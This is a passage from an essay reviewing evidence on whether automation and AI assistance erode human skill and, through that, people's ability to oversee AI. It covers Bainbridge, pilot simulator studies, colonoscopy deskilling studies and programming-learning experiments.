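Skill therefore grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β for one skill and nine times β for a harder one, the first skill needs about 620 learners to survive and the second about 4,550. A population of 4,000, close to common estimates for Tasmania, would keep the first and slowly lose the second. The two ratios are invented, and the explanation is disputed. The anthropologist Dwight Read, for example, argued that the simplicity of a toolkit depends more on the demands of the environment than on the number of people.

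Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich took the idea further in "Innovation in the Collective Brain" (2016). They argued that inventions depend much less on exceptional individuals than on large, well-connected populations whose members copy, combine and improve one another's ideas. Such a population can gain knowledge overall even if each member knows less about some things.

If ten villagers all know the same hundred things, they know a hundred things between them. Suppose they then specialise, so that each knows only eighty things, thirty that everyone knows and fifty that nobody else does. Together they now know 530 things (30 + 10 × 50), although each villager knows less than before.

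This answers part of the specialisation claim well. People in a complex society are less able to provide for themselves, as Green Anarchy complained, but that does not mean the society has become less capable. If Henrich is right about Tasmania, people with simple tools also lose skills.

Specialisation does make knowledge easier to lose. Before the villagers specialised, any one of them could die without the village losing knowledge, but afterwards it would lose fifty things with each death. Henrich has also discussed the Inuit of north-west Greenland, who lost the kayak and the bow and arrow after an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their most knowledgeable members. They went without for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again. They recovered the skills because another group had kept them, and there may be no such group if everyone has come to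 rely on the same machine.

Knowledge also has to reach the person who needs it in time. The engineers who run the GPS satellites know far more about positioning than any hunter does, but they could not have warned Alianakuluk's party about the ridges ahead. An increase in total knowledge also doesn't answer the complaint that experts gain power over everyone else.

### Braverman and the skill that jobs require

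Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, thought that employers decided who would hold knowledge at work, and did so to gain control. A craftsman who alone understands his job can set his own pace and bargain over his pay. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman described how managers who followed the engineer Frederick Taylor studied what craftsmen did, moved the planning into an office, and sent detailed instructions back to the workshop. This also saved money, because an employer who had split a job into parts needed to pay a skilled wage only for the parts that required skill.

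One of Braverman's examples was the machine tool. A machinist used to read a drawing, work out the order of the cuts, and make them. With numerical control, a programmer planned the cuts in advance and stored them on tape, while a less trained operator loaded the metal and watched. Braverman thought that machinists could have learned the programming, and that employers had chosen to keep it from them. He therefore blamed the people who controlled the machine rather than the machine. The *Fifth Estate* had given up that view as it moved toward primitivism.

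Later researchers found many trades that fit his description, but no general fall in the skill jobs require. The sociologist Kenneth Spenner reviewed the evidence in 1983 and found that some jobs had become more skilled and others less, with little overall change. In 2003, the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found that routine tasks had declined in American jobs between 1960 and 1998, while tasks that called for problem-solving or complex communication had grown, especially in industries that adopted computers quickly. This fits Kaczynski's forecast better than Bradford's.

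These studies measured the skill that jobs required, not the skills that individual workers kept or lost. If a firm replaces ten typists with one systems analyst, the average skill of its jobs rises, although none of the typists has learned anything. A draughtsman who moves from paper to design software may need more training than before and still lose the ability to draw a plan by hand. The evidence against Braverman is therefore strong evidence against a general decline in skilled work, but much weaker evidence against skill atrophy.

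His machine operator also represents a job that became common, in which a worker watches a process that somebody else planned and has to act when it goes wrong.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, who worked on industrial process control, examined the job that automation leaves to human operators in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She wrote that designers tend to see operators as slow and unreliable, so they try to remove them. But designers make mistakes too, and build some of them into the system. They also leave the operator with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

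Taking over from automation requires skills that the operator now seldom uses. An experienced operator can bring a process under control with a few well-judged adjustments, but one who is out of practice may correct too much, wait to see the result, and correct again, making the process oscillate. Automation also tends to fail in unusual conditions, so the operator needs more skill than usual after a long period of less practice.

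Bainbridge applied the same reasoning to knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn which actions work by trying them and seeing the results. The first operators of automated plants had previously run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later operators would never have a chance to acquire the skills the plants were relying on. Her argument covers both skill atrophy and never-skilling.

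Even a skilled operator needs to know what state the process is in. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

Watching for rare events is difficult in itself. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not do it effectively for more than about half an hour. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if it stops working.

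Bainbridge also described a problem that more practice would not solve. When engineers give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge, who wanted automation to work better, published this version of the complexity claim twelve years before Kaczynski's manifesto.

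Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Gaube and colleagues list three forms of effective oversight and treat handover, in which a person takes over from a failing AI, as the least demanding. Bainbridge's argument suggests that even handover demands a good deal.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

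Bainbridge relied more on reasoning and examples than on new measurements. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested some of the same ideas with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. Each pilot spent most of a day in a NASA simulator. A second pilot, working for the researchers, carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

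The researchers first tested how well the pilots could read their instruments and handle the controls. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing with varying amounts of automation. Only 2 of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that guides the pilot's steering, turned off. They still flew well without either aid. On arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 when the autopilot was on. During the aborted landing, they missed an assigned speed less often with the flight director off (2 of 32 cases) than when they followed it by hand (12 of 32).

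The researchers then took away the computer that tracks the aircraft along its route and asked the pilots to navigate with radio beacons. All 16 had trained extensively with beacons but no longer practised with them. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, but only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum height, and six failed to fly the correct heading afterwards. They remembered how to work the equipment but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

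In the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and then introduced three faults:

| Fault | Pilots who noticed a problem | Pilots who diagnosed it | What happened to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 left their assigned height |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 left their assigned heading |
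| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 came close to a stall |

The pilots were good at detecting that something was wrong, but they had more difficulty finding the cause and correcting the problem before it affected the flight. Five pilots never compared the faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times.

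The pilots' physical skills held up better than their mental ones, which makes it more plausible that Rousseau's claim about the body also applies to mental work. Overseeing AI is also much more like tracking a process and diagnosing its faults than like steering.

But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once. They had no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers and no comparison group that had kept navigating by beacon. Because the pilots reported thorough training and little recent practice, the researchers inferred that their skills had faded. In an earlier experiment that they cite, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly by instruments, tested them, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly. However, these pilots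 had stopped flying completely, whereas airline pilots still supervise the work when a computer does it.

Attention may matter as much as practice. While the pilots flew, an experimenter asked them roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose them if they let their minds drift. The correlations could also arise if pilots who are inattentive by temperament did badly on the day without having lost any skill.

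Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airlines handled the three faults no better than the other pilots, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar faults.

### An accounting team without its software

Office workers can lose skills in a similar way, although their mistakes seldom set off an alarm. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied an IT service firm that had automated its fixed-asset accounting, which tracks things a company owns for years, such as machinery, and spreads their cost over their working lives. The automation appeared successful, but when managers decided to stop using the software, it became clear that the staff had lost some of the skill they needed to work without it.

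*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) explained how such a loss builds up. As people rely more on automation, they and their organisation become complacent. They pay less attention to what the software is doing, to assessing its output and to maintaining their own competence. Their skill therefore declines, and they and their managers may not notice.

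An invented example shows why assessing the output takes skill. Suppose the software spreads the cost of a €100,000 machine over twenty years, although the machine will last only ten. It then records a cost of €5,000 a year instead of €10,000 and overstates the firm's annual profit by €5,000. The arithmetic is correct, so to find the error an accountant has to ask how long such a machine lasts and know why the answer matters.

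*What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought that complacency had caught his team off guard. His view is reasonable if the software saved more over the years than the disruption cost. The case also gives little support to the lock-in claim, because the firm gave up software it had relied on, and the researchers examined ways of recovering the lost skills. But primitivists make that claim about whole societies, so a single firm is weak evidence either way. A study of one firm also cannot show how common such skill losses are or how large they tend to be.

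### Practice and decay

MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, points out that armed forces have the same problem in an extreme form. Soldiers have to stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. A simple model can show how much skill people keep when they practise less.

Let s be a person's skill, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each month the person loses a fraction d of that skill. If they did every case by hand, practice would restore a fraction g of whatever skill was missing. If they do only a share p of the cases by hand, their skill changes each month by

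pg(1 − s) − ds.

Skill settles at the level where the gain equals the loss:

s = pg ÷ (pg + d).

All the rates in this example are invented. Suppose g is 0.10 and d is 0.02. The skill of someone who does every case by hand settles at 0.10 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.83. If a machine handles nine cases in ten, the person's skill settles at 0.01 ÷ 0.03, or about 0.33. The table adds a second skill that fades ten times more slowly, with d at 0.002.

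| Share of cases done by hand | Skill that fades quickly (d = 0.02) | Skill that fades slowly (d = 0.002) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Half | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| A fifth | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| A tenth | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Halving practice does fairly little harm to either skill. Cutting it to a tenth badly harms the skill that fades quickly, while the one that fades slowly holds up. The pilots' mental and physical skills differed in much the same way.

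The decline is also slow. A veteran who starts with a skill of 0.83 and drops to a tenth of her former practice is still at about 0.68 after a year, and takes almost two years to fall halfway to her new level. A newcomer who starts at zero and gets the same small amount of practice reaches only about 0.10 in the first year and never gets above 0.33. An employer who tested only the veterans after a year would see a modest loss and miss most of the problem that Bainbridge expected in the next generation.

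In the model, if the veteran settles at 0.33 and then goes back to doing every case by hand, she recovers to above 0.70 within a year. This assumes that her employer still has cases to give her and can wait while she relearns the work.

The model is also crude in assuming that every case is equally instructive. The cases that a machine leaves to people may be the hardest ones and may teach them more. If each remaining case taught three times as much, skill would settle at 0.60 instead of 0.33. But a beginner may need the easy cases to learn from the hard ones.

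The result also depends on how much practice a person gets from checking the machine's work. Suppose checking a case teaches a third as much as doing it. A person who does a tenth of the cases and carefully checks the rest gets as much practice as someone who does four-tenths by hand (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 3), and her skill settles at 0.67. If she only glances at the machine's work, she learns almost nothing from it, and her skill settles close to 0.33. Standard procedure required the 747 pilots to check each new course against a chart while the computer navigated, yet 15 of the 16 made significant errors when they had to navigate without it.

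## Does AI assistance weaken the skills of the people who use it?

A person who works with a good AI and then loses access to it will usually do worse, but that alone does not mean the person has lost a skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites research by Wiles and others on consultants without a technical background. AI gave these consultants new abilities in data science, but the abilities did not last once they lost access. They did not lose a skill, because they never had it themselves. To show that people have lost a skill, a study must compare their unaided work with other unaided work, not with work done using AI.

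Few researchers have made that comparison. The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from a single medical procedure, colonoscopy, and many of the experiments on learners last an hour or less.

### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Colonoscopy is convenient for studying skill because higher detection rates are associated with fewer later cancers, and researchers can calculate the rate in the same way with or without AI.

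*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines the records of 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. In the three months before, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, they found one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI, or 22.4 per cent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

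The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent is a difference between patients who came before the AI system was installed and patients who came after. The centres belonged to a randomised trial, but it randomised the dates on which the installed system switched itself on or off, not which patients came before or after installation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, rightly describes this as a non-randomised before-and-after comparison.

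Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier doctors may have had less time for each patient or been more tired. The patients also differed somewhat, but adjusting for their age and sex barely changed the result.

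Even with AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 186 of 734 examinations, or 25.3 per cent, a lower rate than they had managed without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of such systems may exaggerate their benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without them. But a heavier workload could have produced the same figures if it lowered detection on days with and without AI, and the AI made up for part of the loss.

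The fall was also much larger among the five female endoscopists, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The fourteen men's rate went from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. The women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. Since they started from a high rate, some of their decline may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres with the highest initial rates. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

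Even if the AI caused the whole fall, disuse is an unlikely explanation, because these doctors had decades of experience and kept using the skill nearly as often as before during the three months in question. They did 795 unaided examinations in the first period and at least 648 in the second. The second count leaves out the first hundred colonoscopies at each centre after the installation, some of which were presumably unaided.

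A change in attention is more plausible. Osmani asked whether the doctors were "simply changing their habits", and Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when the AI was off. Troya and others found in an earlier experiment that endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal, took this to mean that doctors wait for the AI's markings instead of searching systematically.

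Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable reading in another letter, which has the same title as the original study. Doctors who can rely on a machine to spot polyps may shift their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the machine is absent or wrong. Nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had improved at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

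### Norway and Japan

Yuichi Mori also took part in a Norwegian study that found no such decline, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. This measure is rougher than the adenoma detection rate because it depends on judging size by eye.

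The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI, 26.7 per cent with it, and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. The difference between the first and last phases was not statistically significant for either group.

However, these results are compatible with a fairly large loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection would have dropped from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as much as in Poland. The less experienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, and young doctors might be expected to improve in that time with or without AI. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, so it could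 not show whether these doctors had learned more slowly. Three of the seven also did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the harm comes from a habit of waiting for the AI, it may fade after doctors stop using AI, so both results could be right.

That explanation fits the longest study less well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. Half the examination rooms had AI, so the doctors alternated between working with and without it, much as the Polish doctors did. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. Unaided detection did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas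 beforehand maintained a higher detection rate even in the rooms without AI.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* described this as reassuring, but noted that the study covered a single centre and no beginners, and that developers of the AI were among its authors. (The editorial also mistakenly said that the Polish decline was worst among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were experienced.) The matching was also imperfect. Doctors found invasive cancer in 31 of the patients examined without AI and 16 of those examined with it. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues attributed the gap mostly to unmeasured differences between the patients.

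The three studies provide weak evidence that AI makes experienced endoscopists worse at unaided detection, and no good evidence that they lose the skill through lack of practice. The Polish and Japanese doctors did about half their examinations unaided throughout. A study of doctors who had worked with AI every day for ten years would be a much better test.

### Programmers learning a new library

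Shen and Tamkin looked for never-skilling instead. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on finding errors, working out what a piece of code did, and explaining the ideas behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin tested these abilities because they considered them the ones people need to supervise AI-written code.

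The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, and largest on the questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how to do so. They took only about two minutes longer on average, a difference that could be chance, although four of the 26 ran out of time on the second task.

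Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted in the result | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
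| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Programmers who asked for explanations scored about as well as those who had no AI. What people asked for seems to have mattered much more than how many messages they sent. The programmers who kept sending their errors to the chatbot took the longest and learned the least.

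But some of these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so curious programmers may have asked more questions and would also learn more from any task. The experiment was short, and the quiz followed immediately. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a fixed fee and told them to finish as fast as possible, so nobody had much reason to study the library. Programmers in late 2026 are also more likely to hand a whole task to an agent than to consult a chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people no longer have to think about what to ask, but they did not test this.

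### Giving up sooner

AI assistance can impair people's unaided work within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had a chatbot that already had the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The second experiment repeated the first with better controls, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

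| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided (had AI / never had it) | Skipped (had AI / never had it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first result is probably too large. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who were poor at fractions could meet that threshold by copying the chatbot's answers. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before anyone could use the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

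Skipping explains part of the lower scores, but at most about half. In the reading experiment, for example, the share of questions skipped was 7 percentage points higher among people who had used AI, and the share solved was 13 points lower. Even if they had answered all the extra skipped questions correctly, a gap of 6 points would remain.

These experiments do not show atrophy, because people do not forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. The group without AI had just practised on a dozen similar problems, while most of the other group had been getting answers from the AI. Liu and colleagues also suspect that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. Participants received the same pay whether they solved or skipped a problem, so an accountant with a deadline might persevere where they did not. Liu and colleagues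 tested people immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts for even an hour.

In the second experiment, participants who had mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. Some of that gap could come from a difference between the people, rather than from the hints, that the test beforehand did not detect. There must have been such a difference, perhaps in determination, between two other groups that did the same unaided practice. The 37 people who had the chatbot but said they had not used it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the group that never had one.

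The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (August 2026), an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with help available on request, then without it again. Participants who asked for help did worse at the end, but they may have been struggling already. People asked more often when help was easier to get, which suggests that convenience drives some of the reliance.

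### Hints instead of answers

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues avoided this difficulty in "Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning" (2025) by randomising the kind of help given to nearly a thousand mathematics students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on problems and then took an exam without aids. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, others had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third group had a tutor built on the same model. The tutor had hints written by teachers and instructions not to give away the answer.

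Students with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those with books and notes, then 17 per cent lower in the exam. Students with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same as the books-and-notes group in the exam. Liu and colleagues say the tutor only "partially mitigated" the harm, but that group showed no clear loss in the exam.

The tutor more than doubled students' practice scores, but they showed no clear gain in learning over classmates who had worked from a book. Practice scores were a very poor guide to how much students had learned, and a teacher who saw only those scores would have thought both chatbots were a success.

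This is the best evidence that the design of an AI affects how much its users learn, because the students did not choose which version they got. But it covers only teenagers who studied school mathematics for a few sessions and took an exam shortly afterwards. According to Liu and colleagues, André Barcaui found lasting harm to undergraduates' performance after coursework with AI, so the effect may not always wear off quickly.

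### People who learned from the AI

In some cases people do better unaided after working with AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about five thousand customer-support agents for "Generative AI at Work" (2025). During customer chats, an AI suggested replies that the agents could use, edit or ignore. On average they resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most.

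The AI occasionally went down, which let the economists observe the agents without it. During these outages, agents who had been using the AI still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived. The improvement was larger among those who had used it for longer and had followed its suggestions more closely. The agents had evidently learned from the AI, since merely copying its replies should have taught them nothing. It had been trained on the company's past conversations and tended to suggest what the best agents did. In Henrich's model, this amounts to giving every novice a highly skilled person to imitate.

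Speed is a limited measure of skill because an agent can be quick and wrong. But the agents used the AI for months in a real job, and their unaided performance improved.

Surgical trainees have learned from AI in a similar way. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes an experiment in which trainees used a surgical robot to practise stitching a kidney wound while an AI showed them the path an expert's instrument would follow. They outperformed a control group in three sessions without this guidance. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who had trained conventionally, but their study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

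In these cases the learner still did the task and could compare their own judgment with the AI's suggestion. When the AI marks a polyp that a trainee overlooked, she learns what she missed. An expert who would have seen the polyp anyway learns nothing from the mark and may start to rely on such marks. The same system could therefore help trainees and slightly harm experts. Pedersen and colleagues tested both groups with one system, however, and found no clear lasting change in either.

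Competitive programmers may show both effects. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked in their practice records for a pattern that suggested AI use. A stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who had reached the major student contests, which forbid AI. Among users who had started in the AI era and reached the main university contest, those whose practice had shifted further toward the pattern even tended to do better without AI. The researchers' explanation is that the contests select people who use AI to supplement their practice and shut out those who use it as a replacement. The records cannot establish this because they show only what users submitted, not how they arrived at it.

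### Brain activity and questionnaires

Two other kinds of study attracted more attention in 2025 than their evidence deserved. In "Your Brain on ChatGPT", Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays, and found weaker connections between brain regions in those who used ChatGPT. Only 18 people returned for the session in which users and non-users swapped places. Weaker connections while someone is using ChatGPT do not necessarily mean that the person has lost any ability.

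Michael Gerlich's survey linked frequent AI use to poorer critical thinking. In a survey about AI use by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Shen and Tamkin note that surveys like these cannot show that AI was the cause, since people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. Workers' fears do not measure skill loss either. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) mentions a survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Experienced staff may be no better at judging their own skill than the medical students in Cleary's study.

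### What the results mean for the disuse claim

The main studies differ in the kind of loss they could have revealed, and in how long people had worked with the AI.

| Study | Loss it could reveal | What the AI did | Time with AI | Unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Atrophy | Marked polyps | About 3 months | Lower |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Atrophy | Marked polyps | Months | No clear change |
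| Okumura and colleagues | Atrophy | Marked polyps | 3 years | No decline |
| Shen and Tamkin | Never-skilling | Wrote or explained code | Up to 35 minutes | Lower |
| Liu and colleagues | Missed practice, less persistence | Gave answers or hints | About 10 minutes | Lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Never-skilling | Gave answers | 4 sessions | Lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Never-skilling | Gave hints | 4 sessions | About the same |
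| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Atrophy or never-skilling | Suggested replies | Months | Higher |

No study of modern AI users has properly tested the claim that skills fade with disuse. The endoscopists already had the skill but kept using it, and the students and programmers were learning something new. The claim may well be true of AI users, since it was true of the pilots in Mengelkoch's experiment and there is no obvious reason why people who stop reading scans or writing code should be exempt. But the AI studies add little to what was already known about practice.

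The evidence for never-skilling is better. Two randomised experiments, one with programmers and one with school students, found that people learned less when an AI could do the work for them. These learners resemble the younger hunters in Igloolik, except that in the experiments the AI itself caused them to learn less.

The evidence gives less support to Zerzan's broader claim that people are losing skills in general. The support agents and the surgical trainees gained skill from the technology, and the students who used the tutor lost none. A primitivist could argue that the agents' new skill isn't worth having, but that is harder to argue about surgery.

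Knowing that people learn by doing is enough to predict that copying answers teaches them very little. It is also reason to expect that the outcome depends on how much of the task the AI takes over, which the primitivist writers had no reason to consider.

### The missing years

The effects of years of heavy use on people's skills matter most for the oversight of AI, but no study of AI has measured them. The closest case is still Rinta-Kahila's accountants, who had used their older, non-AI software for more than a decade, according to Scientific American, but a single team is very limited evidence.

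*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the gap is hard to fill. AI companies have records of how millions of people use their systems, but these show people using skills they already have and reveal little about whether newcomers are becoming skilled. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper adds that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

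Researchers also can't work out the long-run effect by multiplying a short-run one. The 6-point gap that Liu and colleagues found after a few minutes might grow with every month of use, or it might disappear by the next morning or once people get used to switching between aided and unaided work. If skills fade as slowly as in the simple model of practice and decay, researchers who stop after three months will miss most of the loss.

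A long study would need a comparison group of people who do the same work without AI, and such people are becoming hard to find. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter still did, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin got a clean comparison only after moving to another recruitment platform and checking recordings of the participants' screens. Researchers could hardly keep up that kind of checking in a study that lasted ten years instead of an hour.

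## Must a person be able to do a task in order to check an AI's work on it?

People who learn less because an AI does their work might still be able to check that work. So the argument that lost skill leads to lost oversight must also assume that people who cannot do a task well unaided cannot reliably judge whether an AI has done it well. No primitivist text supplies this premise. There are everyday examples for and against it. People who can't cook can tell that a soup is too salty, and a passenger who can't drive can tell whether the taxi has reached the right address. But few patients could read a surgeon's notes and tell whether she had chosen the right operation.

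### Why checking may need the skill of doing

Plausible errors are the hardest to catch. Suppose an AI drafts a ten-year lease with a clause that lets the tenant leave after five years. A definition on another page starts those five years at the first renewal, so the tenant is bound for the full ten. Each passage reads well on its own, but a lawyer who has made this mistake in her own drafting knows to compare them. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues more generally that junior lawyers, traders and clinicians gain the knowledge they need to check work by drafting contracts, building pricing models and writing up patients, so juniors who leave all this to AI eventually cannot evaluate what it produces.

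Checking work can take more effort than doing it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on scientists who hand research tasks to AI agents, argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script requires more concentration than writing one. The reviewer has to reconstruct the author's reasoning before judging it, while the author comes to understand the script by writing it. On this view, auditing an experiment for subtle bugs takes the same expertise as building it.

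Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, have described the same problem in their own work. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). Some worried about a "paradox of supervision": supervising Claude takes the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may erode. One engineer cared less about being able to code without AI than about being able to "safely use AI for the tasks that I care about". A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and said that only someone with experience would have recognised the problem.

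Their colleagues disagreed about how much this mattered. One admitted that their own skills were atrophying but expected to regain them if needed. Another objected that people who talk of "getting rusty" assume programmers will someday go back to writing code as they used to. That is a good reply to someone who wants to keep coding skills for their own sake, but it doesn't address the worry about supervision, because a programmer who never writes code again may still need to know how to write it in order to review it.

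The interviews are evidence of what engineers worried about, but Anthropic did not test whether heavy users caught fewer of Claude's errors. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The engineers' choices about what to delegate are more informative. They mostly gave Claude work they could check easily, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. One called Claude amazing wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". So even engineers who worried about supervision thought some work was much easier to check than to do.

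### How many AI errors do people catch?

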